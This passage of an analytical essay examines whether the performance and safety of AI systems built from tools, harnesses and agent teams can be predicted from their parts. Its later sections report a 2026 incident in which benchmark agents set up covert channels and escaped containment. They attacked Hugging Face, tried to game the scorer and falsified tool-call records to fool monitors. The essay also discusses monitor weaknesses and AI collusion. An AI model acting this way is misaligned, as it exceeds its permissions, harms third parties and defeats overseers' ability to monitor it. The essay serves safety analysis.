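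Part of the disagreement may come from where the training started. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model sometimes got right, while the models that learned nothing in *Select and Improve* began with problems of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it has nothing to strengthen in a model that never succeeds. This difference doesn't explain Ma and Anand's result, or why Yuan and colleagues' model reached only 15% on new pairs after training on correct solutions to pairs.

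Training on single skills was rarely enough for models to combine them, and the experiments are more consistent on this point. Practice on combinations can make a large difference, even in models already trained to reason. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a model has practised combining skills, which its separate scores don't show.

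### What a tool call changes

A tool call resembles the two-call condition in *When Skills Fail to Compose*, because the model receives the intermediate result as text. A calculator does arithmetic outside the model's network, so it can't interfere with the model's other skills the way the two blocks did. The experiment used no tools, so this is an inference, but it gives a reason to expect a model's skill to combine more reliably with a tool than with another of the model's skills.

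In the experiment, the model was also told which skills to use and in what order. An agent usually has to work this out itself, and a mistake may produce no error message. If the agent swaps the digits of 26647378 before shifting them, it gets 24637876 instead of 66747328, even though it did both steps correctly.

He and colleagues tested part of this problem on requests that needed one or several tool calls. A small model trained only on single calls did not generalise well to requests that needed several. A model trained on several calls did well on both. The test was a small pilot, but it suggests that writing one correct call and planning a set of calls are partly separate skills.

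In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) compared two ways of giving a model a long task. A harness is the software around a model that decides what goes into each call. In one version, the model received the whole task in its prompt. In the other, the harness stored the material outside the prompt, and the model wrote code that sent short pieces of it to fresh calls. The team trained both versions on short tasks, then tested them on tasks of the same kind that were 2 to 64 times longer. The version that divided up the work did nearly as well on the long tasks as on the short ones, while the other version did much worse on them. Each fresh call looked like something the model could already do, however long the whole task was.

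A third version could also hand work to other calls, but on short tasks it had learned habits, such as reading only a fixed part of the material, that failed when there was more to read. Because it had the same underlying model and could also delegate, neither the model's skill at the small pieces nor a list of its tools would have revealed the difference. A tester would have found it by trying a few longer tasks.

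## Whether the gain from tools and teams can be predicted in advance

A developer can test a finished system on a few tasks to see how well it works. But a developer who is deciding whether to add a tool or a second agent needs an estimate before building the system. That estimate requires a way to measure what a tool adds, a rule for when teams of agents help, or a small test that predicts the result of a larger one.

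### Measuring a tool in training compute

The compute-equivalent gain measures a tool's value by how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement. Points on a test are a poor measure because ten points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard to gain on another.

Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 on a test, and in earlier models each tenfold increase in training compute added 20 points. With a calculator, it scores 54. Gaining those 14 points through training alone would have taken about 5 times as much compute (10<sup>14/20</sup>), so the calculator has a compute-equivalent gain of about 5.

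Davidson and colleagues introduced this measure in a 2023 study, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* summarises. They surveyed five kinds of improvement that developers can make after the main training: tools, better prompts, programs that structure a model's reasoning, methods for choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for further training. Their main finding was that some of these improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. The detailed results give a typical range of 5 to 30 times.

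The low cost is the one-time cost of adapting the model, which was always less than 10% of the original training cost and often less than 0.1%. Most of the techniques did not increase the cost of running the model, but some multiplied it by up to about 100. For example, a method that generates 100 answers and picks one is cheap to set up, but users pay for all 100 answers every time.

These figures describe models from 2023 or earlier. Developers now train many models on tool calls from the start, so testing such a model without tools no longer shows how it would have performed without that training.

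### Why the gains do not multiply

The combined gain from two techniques depends on whether they correct the same mistakes. In the example, suppose that asking the model several times and taking its most common answer also adds 14 points, so that this technique and the calculator each have a gain of 5. If they correct different mistakes, the score rises by 28 points to 68, and the combined gain is 5 × 5 = 25. If they correct ten of the same questions, the score rises by only 18 points, and the combined gain is about 8.

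The combined gain can also be more than 25. Generating a hundred proofs helps little if nobody can tell which one is right, and a proof checker helps little if the model generates only one bad proof. Together they might solve problems that neither technique would help with alone. A forecaster can't predict the combined gain from the two separate gains alone, because they don't show which mistakes each technique corrects or whether one technique depends on the other.

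Gains from different tests are even harder to combine. If web search has a gain of 10 on factual questions and a calculator has a gain of 5 on arithmetic, multiplying the two gains gives a number that applies to neither test.

Eli and Joel later tried to forecast how these gains grow over time, in a draft written for SaferAI's work on AI risk. They made only very rough estimates and concluded that there was too little data. They listed how well different techniques combine as one of the most important unknowns, and thought researchers would have to find this out by experiment. They also wanted tests on tasks relevant to dangerous abilities, because an average gain over ordinary benchmarks may not apply to those tasks.

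### The same model with different software

A model's score depends on the software that runs it as well as on its tools, so a list of the tools is not enough to predict the score. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a simple program that gave it a command line, Python and a file editor. It fixed about 33% of the bugs. With the best publicly known program, the same model fixed 62.2%. Such programs often include separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests, allow retries, and use more computation.

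Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when AI systems would reach a 90% success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected this around March 2026 with the best software and in January 2028 with the simple program, so better software was worth almost two years of progress in models. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, it was worth only about six months. They think the difference is smaller there because developers had put much less effort into improving software for Cybench. The gain from better software therefore depends partly on how much effort developers have put into it, which no test of the model can measure.

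The same tool can also help two models by different amounts. In Cui and colleagues' chess puzzles, the engine's list of moves helped gpt-oss-120b more than o3, which had less room to improve.

### When a second agent helps

The gain from a team of agents is harder to predict than the gain from a tool because the agents can help, repeat or mislead one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without checking them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator divided up the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated until they agreed. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also let agents message one another directly.

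The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 configurations in total. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and overall compute budget. The table gives average success rates on five of the benchmarks:

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | About 55% (independent) |
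| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | About 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | About 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

On the sixth benchmark, command-line tasks, independent teams scored 35.0%, slightly above the single agent's 34.4%, while centralised teams scored only 27.8%.

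Compared with the single agent, the results ranged from an 80.8% improvement to a 70.0% decline. The average change was -0.3%, so knowing only that a developer had added more agents was not enough to predict whether performance would rise or fall.

The records of individual runs suggest why. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team used separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and craft the item, although only the crafting needed its own agent. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could study news and regulation while others studied company filings and operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. Someone who had read the two task descriptions might well have predicted which would suit a team.

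The fixed budget also put teams at a disadvantage. Each attempt used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words). A single agent took about 7 turns, so it had almost 670 tokens per turn, while a hybrid team took about 44 turns and had only about 110 per turn. Teams with a much larger budget could reason more between messages, so the losses may be smaller in systems that run for hours.

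### How much agents multiply one another's errors

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while centralised teams, where the orchestrator could catch mistakes, amplified them by a factor of 4.4. The first figure cannot mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers as the single agent, because the single agent already failed more than half of its tasks.

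The figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. The increase in failed tasks was far smaller. Independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Error amplification also did not significantly predict a team's score after controlling for other factors, such as the number of turns. A central check probably helps, but the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 greatly exaggerates its effect on finished work.

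### A formula that ranks better than it predicts

Kim and colleagues also tried to turn their results into a forecasting formula. Its inputs included the model's general capability score, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score on the task, and measures of how each kind of team coordinates. They fitted the formula to some configurations and tested it on others.

On the configurations left out of the fitting, the formula explained about 37% of the variation in scores, where 0% is no better than always predicting the average score and 100% is perfect. It still identified the best arrangement 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a method that used only the models' capability.

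Both results can be true because choosing an arrangement only requires the predicted scores to be in the right order. Suppose the formula predicts 30% for a single agent, 35% for a decentralised team and 45% for a centralised one, and the actual scores are 50%, 55% and 65%. Every prediction is 20 points too low, but the developer still chooses the centralised team, which scores highest.

The 87% figure applies to new configurations on the same six benchmarks. If several models have done best with a centralised team on financial analysis, a forecaster can reasonably expect the next model to do the same. The formula has no separate setting for each benchmark, but each benchmark has a different number of tools, so that number can partly identify the benchmark. When the researchers left out an entire benchmark, they found absolute scores hard to predict. The best team can often be predicted from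 similar combinations, but this does not show that it can be predicted from the parts.

The measures of coordination added little explanatory power. A simpler formula, using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0% of the variation, compared with 37.3% for the full formula. The full formula scored worst of the four versions compared on a standard measure that penalises unnecessary complexity.

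One pattern also weakened when the researchers went from four benchmarks to six. With four, extra coordination clearly did more harm when a task involved many tools. With six, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large and no longer statistically significant. A rule fitted to a few kinds of task may therefore fail on other kinds.

The study's best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but the formula's term for it did not pass their stricter statistical checks. The term that did pass shows only that tasks easier for one agent tend to be easier for a team. The rule matched 94% of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark for software fixes and command-line tasks, though each configuration covered only 20 tasks. Office work was an exception, because decentralised teams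 gained slightly even though the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

### Whether the agents' conversation helps

A team can beat a single agent simply by making more attempts. Five agents that debate for two rounds call the model ten times, so comparing them with a single call doesn't show whether the debate itself helps. To test that, a tester has to give the single model extra attempts too.

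Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, collected such comparisons from nine studies. One of them, by Choi and colleagues (2025), covers 14 pairings of model and benchmark:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Five agents debating | 71.5% |
| Majority vote of five separate answers | 74.7% |

The team would have done better to vote immediately than to debate, even though the debate seems to add 4.5 points. The five separate answers were the agents' own first answers, given before they had discussed anything. Across the nine studies, 53 of 123 apparent gains from teamwork disappeared when the single model could answer several times. On average, teams scored 4.2 points below a single model that had repeated attempts or a matched budget.

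Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple condition for when a debate lowers accuracy. Let *a* be the chance that one round of discussion corrects an agent that is wrong, and *b* the chance that it misleads an agent that is right. Discussion makes the agents less accurate on average if their accuracy beforehand is above

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If a wrong agent has a 30% chance of switching to the right answer in each round (*a*), and a right agent has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one (*b*), debate raises accuracy that starts below 75% and lowers accuracy that starts above it. Agents that start at 60% rise to 66% after one round, while agents that start at 85% fall to 81%. This may help explain why strong agents gain less from teams. The formula assumes that agents are equally easy to sway no matter how many others are right, which is unlikely in a real debate. But a developer could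 still make a rough forecast by measuring *a* and *b* on a small sample.

Conversation between agents helps more when each one knows something different. Suppose three agents each hold a secret number, either 0 or 1, and have to decide whether the total is odd. One or two of the numbers give no clue to the answer, but all three determine it. This is a conjunctive dependency between pieces of information.

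Even then, the agents have to share what they know and use it correctly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with an open model on questions whose evidence was split among the agents. The debating team did better than a cheaper group of agents that did not communicate, but worse than random guessing among the four options and worse than a control debate with mismatched content.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents also do better than teams on questions that require linking several facts, if they can use as many thinking tokens as the whole team. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) considers whether to spend a fixed budget on making a single agent stronger or on running many agents in parallel. An important input to its theory is how quickly a single agent improves with more computation, which a developer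 can measure before building a team.

The success of teams in financial analysis is compatible with these findings. In a typical debate, all the agents start with the same question and the same information. In financial analysis, each agent could look for different documents, so the others could learn from its report.

### Why teams fail and what extra agents add

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied failures of agent teams and, according to Kim and colleagues, identified 14 kinds in three groups: poor specification of the task, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. Imas and colleagues cite the same work for failure rates between 41% and 87%. Without results from a single agent on the same tasks, it is impossible to tell from these rates how much of the failure came from teamwork and how much from the difficulty of the tasks.

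The comparison by Kim and colleagues suggests that using a team introduces some kinds of error and reduces others. Errors that a single agent cannot make, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. But centralised teams forgot or ignored earlier information 8.3% of the time, compared with a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%.

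Imas and colleagues also cite 2026 estimates of how a team's output grows with its size. Ord finds that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents raises output by about 39% to 60%, and ten times as many agents produce three to five times as much. Ord's work and a separate study by Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that adding agents brings about half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. Imas and colleagues point out that these figures probably understate the value of large teams because they leave out the time saved by working in parallel.

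Output doesn't always follow such a curve, so a developer can't rely on tests of two and four agents to forecast the result for sixteen. Some teams peak and then get worse as agents are added. When Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven and then declined, which a forecast based on small teams would have missed. Decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier.

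Mixing models did not reliably help either. On the web research benchmark, centralised teams of strong and weak models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the strong model. With Claude models, however, a weak orchestrator directing strong agents scored 42%, while a team of only strong models scored 32%. The same kind of mixing lowered the scores of OpenAI's and Google's models, so a forecast for Claude based on those two families would have been wrong. But each configuration was tested on at most 100 tasks, so chance could account for much of the difference between Claude's two scores.

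### Forecasting agents from cheaper tests

A forecaster can look for an easily obtained measurement that tends to rise and fall with an agent's score, instead of calculating what each component adds. Pimpale and colleagues used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, and then used that rating to predict the model's benchmark score.

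They tested the method on 38 existing models by fitting it to the older ones and predicting the scores of the best newer ones. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. The tests covered answering questions and following instructions, not agents, and some of the forecasts were for only about two months ahead.

In February 2025 they used the method to forecast three agent benchmarks for January 2026:

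| Benchmark | With simple software | With the best software |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (research engineering, where experts score 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

For SWE-bench Verified, the two forecasts are 33 points apart, more than three times the typical error in the earlier tests. Most of the uncertainty about the whole system therefore came from the software around the model. A high score from a company's own software would be weak evidence about the accuracy of the lower forecast, which assumes a simple program. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because their method did not account for models trained to reason at length.

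The lower forecasts are for new models in familiar software. The higher ones extend the trend in the best combinations people have found, but they cannot predict how well a particular model will work with a particular program.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's project of the same name, predicts agent scores from 100 short questions. The questions come from 19 ordinary benchmarks and are the ones that best separate models that do well as agents from models that do badly. In tests on 14 models, leaving out one at a time, the average error was 3.8 percentage points. The method also picked the better of two models about 84% of the time. It cost around a hundredth as much as an equally accurate estimate from the agent tasks themselves.

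To forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs described in text, the method relied heavily on visual puzzles and questions about web pages. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already do the ordinary coding questions, so these did little to tell them apart. The visual puzzles are useful because strong models tend to be strong at many things, not because fixing bugs requires vision. Training a model specifically on visual puzzles might therefore raise its forecast score without improving its ability to fix bugs.

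On SWE-bench Verified the average error was only 2.1 points, but the method ranked models less well there than on any of the other three benchmarks. When models have similar scores, even small forecast errors can put them in the wrong order. All the models also ran in the same software, so the method predicts how a new model will do on familiar tasks with familiar tools, but it has not been shown to predict how a new combination will do.

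ADeLe, a method published in *Nature* in April 2026, is designed to predict how a known model will do on new tasks. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) explains that the method rates each task on 18 dimensions, such as how much attention and reasoning the task requires and how unusual it is. The researchers use a model's results on many rated tasks to build a profile of its abilities, then compare that profile with the demands of a new task.

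This could help with composite systems, because a tool changes what a task demands of the model. With a calculator, the model does less arithmetic but has to write a correct request. A forecaster could rate the task again with the tool available and compare the new demands with the model's profile. That would predict the system's performance from its parts, but it goes beyond the use that Cambridge Judge Business School describes.

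### Predicting a pairing nobody has tested

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, come closest to forecasting new combinations. They study coding agents, each made up of a language model and a scaffold, which is the software that supplies its tools and instructions. They borrow a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question, and they split an agent's ability into two parts:

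$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{scaffold}} - \beta_{\text{task}})$$

Here the two *θ* terms are the abilities of the model and the scaffold, *β* is the difficulty of the task, and *σ* is an S-shaped function that turns the result into a probability. If a better scaffold adds 1 to an agent's ability, the gain depends on how likely the agent was to succeed before:

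| Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 8 points |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 95% | 98% | 3 points |

The scaffold adds the same amount of ability to each model, but someone who looked only at percentage points might think it suited some models much better than others.

To test the formula, Ge and colleagues hid the results for some pairings of model and scaffold, but kept the results for each model with other scaffolds and each scaffold with other models. They then measured how well the formula separated successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula scored 0.930, compared with 0.852 using only the difficulty of each task and 0.949 for a version fitted with the hidden results included. Results were similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

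This is good evidence that some combinations are predictable, since the formula had no special term for how well a particular model and scaffold fit together. But its estimates for each component came from other combinations on the same benchmark. On a new benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the best version scored only 0.696, compared with 0.913 for a version that used results from that benchmark. The formula cannot make predictions for a model or scaffold that is missing from its data, and the study left out agents that use several models. Ge and colleagues warn that the two abilities may stop adding up so neatly as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

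Specialised systems may also be exceptions to this pattern. A coding scaffold gives most models similar help, whereas a chess engine supplies a skill that some models lack more than others. If the scores in Cui and colleagues' chess puzzles are treated as probabilities of success, the engine's moves added about 1.2 to o3's ability and 1.8 to gpt-oss-120b's. A forecast that assumed the same gain for both models would have underestimated the gain for gpt-oss-120b, the weaker of the two.

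A forecast for a new pairing can still save some testing. For 30 pairings on SWE-bench Verified, the formula's estimate before any testing was about as accurate as an estimate from ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the formula no longer had an advantage, because the pairing's own results gave a better estimate.

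## Whether safe parts make a safe whole

A forecast of an agent's score can be a few points out and still be useful, but for safety, a developer often wants to know that a system will never do certain things at all. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that a whole system may be able to do a forbidden thing even when testers have shown that none of its components can.

### The smallest unsafe combination

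The smallest case involves three abilities. Suppose A is reading patients' medical records, B is posting on a public website, and F, which the hospital forbids, is publishing a patient's records. Any system with both A and B can do F. If one agent has only A and another has only B, each passes when tested separately, but they can do F if they work together and share what they have.

This is a conjunctive dependency, and the problem could not arise without one. If every new ability followed from a single earlier one, two agents together could do only what one of them could already do alone, and testing that agent could reveal it.

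Spera's conclusion that better components cannot repair this failure is too strong. Testing each agent separately can guarantee that no team of agents can publish the hospital's medical records, if the tests exclude every agent that can read them. The hospital then loses every harmless use of that ability, such as warning a doctor about a patient's allergies.

### Following what the abilities unlock

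Spera uses a procedure called closure to find everything a team can do. It starts with the team's existing abilities, adds every ability they unlock, and repeats this with the larger set until a round adds nothing new. If the final set contains no forbidden ability, the team is safe under the stated rules.

Spera's example is a system that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two abilities, and eight rules determine what they unlock:

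| Round | New abilities | What unlocks them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Understand the request; retrieve the user's profile | | 2 |
| 1 | Search flights; search hotels; check visa rules | Understanding the request | 5 |
| 2 | Find the best price | The profile and both searches | 6 |
| 3 | Book a flight | The best price and the visa check | 7 |
| 3 | Book a hotel | The best price | 8 |
| 4 | Issue an itinerary | Both bookings | 9 |
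| 4 | Sell travel insurance | The flight booking | 10 |
| 4 | Recommend local activities | The hotel booking | 11 |
| 5 | Offer a discounted package | Both bookings and the insurance | 12 |

A sixth round adds nothing, so the system has twelve abilities. Suppose that two agents each have one of the two starting abilities. The agent that understands requests can search for flights and hotels and check visa rules, but it cannot find the best price without the user's profile. The agent with the profile gains no other abilities. The two agents have five abilities between them when they work separately and twelve when they work together. If the company had forbidden its agents to book flights, each would have passed a test on its own.

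Checking one team this way is quick, even with thousands of rules. A company might prefer to compare each new team with a list of every smallest unsafe combination, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one ability. Spera states that even deciding whether a given set belongs on the list is computationally hard in general. This looks like a mistake, because running closure on the whole set, and then again with each ability removed in turn, decides it quickly. The difficulty is that the list can be very long. If a forbidden act takes ten steps and either of two tools can do each step, there are 1,024 smallest unsafe sets of tools.

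### What the proof leaves out

The idea is old, as Spera acknowledges. Logicians described the same structure in the 1970s, and computer security specialists have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions that are harmless separately. Spera adds a version for AI agents and has a provisional patent on the method.

The proof also assumes that an agent either lacks an ability or has it and never fails at it. Real agents succeed some of the time, which can make a combination either safer or more dangerous than closure implies. If A and B each work half the time and fail independently, a single attempt at F succeeds only a quarter of the time. But an agent that testers recorded as unable to do A may manage it once in a thousand attempts. If a thousand such agents each try once, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Spera leaves a version with probabilities for later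 work.

A more serious limit is that closure needs the rules in advance. It finds that A and B lead to F only if somebody has already written that rule down, and by then the result is no longer very surprising. If a developer overlooks a rule, the procedure will report an unsafe team as safe. Spera suggests learning the rules from records of what agents have done, but how many records this would take is an open question. Such records would also be a poor guide to combinations that no agent has tried.

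Spera found conjunctive dependencies in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools. They are common, then, but most are probably harmless, like an itinerary that requires both a flight and a hotel. Nobody checked whether any of the 900 tasks led to something dangerous, and Spera does not claim that any did. The figure may change, because an automatic rule identified the dependencies in the larger of the two datasets the tasks came from, and Spera had not yet repeated the analysis on two other datasets.

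But Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself. Such misuse requires a person who intends harm, but in July 2026 a large number of agents began working together and attacked another company without being asked to do either.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sealed environment, but all able to fetch software packages from one shared service. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used that service to leave a message asking for ideas. Other agents found the message and replied.

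Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

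According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI (2026) at first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the main motive was to learn how the test would be scored. The agents had already worked out a way to produce the answers, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they had. They had got this belief from a paper about the benchmark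 and passed it on to newcomers along with their genuine discoveries.

### What working together added

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest example is what the agents learned about the scoring. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the answer is scored. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the message board after they had stopped, and one of them revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. A single agent cannot do this, however capable it is, because another agent must still be running to read the information.

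Experiments like this could make an agent fail its own task, and the agent gained nothing from the result. Agents took part anyway, sometimes under pressure from others. According to SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace told a security conference that agents with different tasks reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time.

The message board also preserved knowledge. The agent that had posted the first message passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more time left. The newcomer became the main organiser, and at its most active it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the reviewers picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

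Discoveries spread quickly among the agents. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another agent reproduced it and posted the method. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that its task was impossible and wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue."

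The agents often coordinated clumsily. One proposed a risky action and promised to wait for objections, but went ahead after only about 40 seconds. Another tried a dangerous experiment at a peer's request and never came back, and others then warned everyone not to repeat it. When agents began accidentally posting under one another's names, some introduced digital signatures, but at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

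The message counts are more reliable than the conclusion about what a lone agent could have done, which is a judgement because nobody gave a single agent the same total budget and compared the results. The reviewers also could not run the internal research model. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. One reviewer half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The reviewers caught Sol making errors, suspected that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

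### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

The incident is not a clean example of Spera's theorem, because the individual agents were already unsafe. In May, an agent stuck on a spreadsheet task had tried on its own to break through the shared service to reach the internet. In July, two agents independently took control of the machines that were supposed to contain them. Tests of single agents could have revealed that they would try to break out, though working together made them much more dangerous.

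OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": some tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their own work. There is good evidence that some tasks were impossible. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own tests. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also warns that agents can combine weaknesses and permissions into routes of attack that someone assessing each weakness separately may miss.

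But it is hard to call the cooperation unexpected, given what had happened in the previous two months:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the shared service asking others for a missing file |
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using the message board that has grown from such notes |
| 27 June | Staff investigating an alert find the message board, but advise that the test need not stop |
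| 4 July | The agents' activity overloads the shared service |
| 6 July | OpenAI finishes clearing the board and fixing the weakness the agents had used |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board by a different method |

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem before testing resumed. It had closed one way for the agents to communicate, but they still tended to look for others. OpenAI now accepts that some early signs could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders handling incidents had not recognised how much the agents' communication mattered. It did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, a week after the attack.

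The attack was therefore unforeseen, and tests of each agent alone would probably not have predicted its scale. But it could have been predicted from similar combinations, because earlier groups of agents with access to the same service had already cooperated in the same way. A forecaster who knew about the events of May and June would have had good reason to expect another message board. It would have been harder to predict that the agents would target Hugging Face, though agents had also used exposed Hugging Face accounts in May.

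### The case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gave the best-known argument that a system of many parts can be easier to govern than a single general agent. He proposed that a growing collection of AI services, each with a limited job, could together become able to do almost anything. A translation service may know a great deal about the world, but its task ends when it has translated the text. Developers can test such a service separately, limit the information it receives and remembers, and reuse it once they trust it. In a single general agent, the same skills are hidden inside a system that may have its own aims and a reason to deceive its testers.

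In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler warns that connected services might start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build, and he calls for more research on how to prevent this. He does not claim that testing each service separately is enough. He argues that such problems are easier to handle in a system of stable, limited parts than in one powerful agent that can modify itself.

The agents in the July incident could write and run programs, and some had budgets that lasted for days, so they were far from being limited services. Even so, the incident weakens one part of Drexler's argument, which is that optimising a system for a bounded task would discourage everything else because effort on anything else is wasted. Each ExploitGym task was bounded to one program and one weakness to use. But in training, OpenAI had sometimes unintentionally rewarded the research model for reaching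 its goal by a forbidden route, which made such behaviour more common. A narrow goal does not limit the means a system will use unless the training or the environment limits them too.

### Components that check one another

In a system of several parts, some parts can also check others. One service can propose a plan, a second can look for faults in it, and a third can propose an alternative. A central check probably helps with ordinary mistakes, as Kim and colleagues' comparison of agent teams suggested.

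Spera's framework has no natural place for a reviewer who stops private records from going online. In the framework, abilities only unlock other abilities, so adding a component can never make a system safer and removing one can never make it more dangerous. That is true of a hospital's record reader, but adding a reviewer can make the system safer. Including the reviewer would require changing the rule so that F requires A, B and the reviewer's approval. The change helps only if every route to F goes through the reviewer. If the agents have another way to publish, the original rule still holds.

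Even during the attack on Hugging Face, one agent sometimes restrained another. An agent that had gained access to an email account asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent did not send the email. But this check depended on agents that were taking part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, but none of them alerted anyone.

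A separate model reviewing the agents' actions might have done better. OpenAI offers its customers one that examines risky tool calls before they run, but it was not in use during the tests. When OpenAI later tried it on records of the incident, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that its ordinary product software and instructions cut the rate at which agents broke into other systems by more than 99%. Both results are preliminary, and OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for.

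Also, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer they imagined rather than that reviewer, and some learned to falsify the record of their own tool calls. A monitor that reads a falsified record is a weak check. Wijk and colleagues found small tests of such falsification in about 7% of their transcripts. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts conflict unless those logs differ from the transcripts the reviewers received.

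A second check also adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If they miss the same actions, 10% still get through. Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case.

### What decides between the two views

Drexler listed conditions that make it easier or harder for AI systems to collude. The list was about systems that answer questions and might agree to deceive people, but it can also be applied to the agents in July:

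| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | The agents in July |
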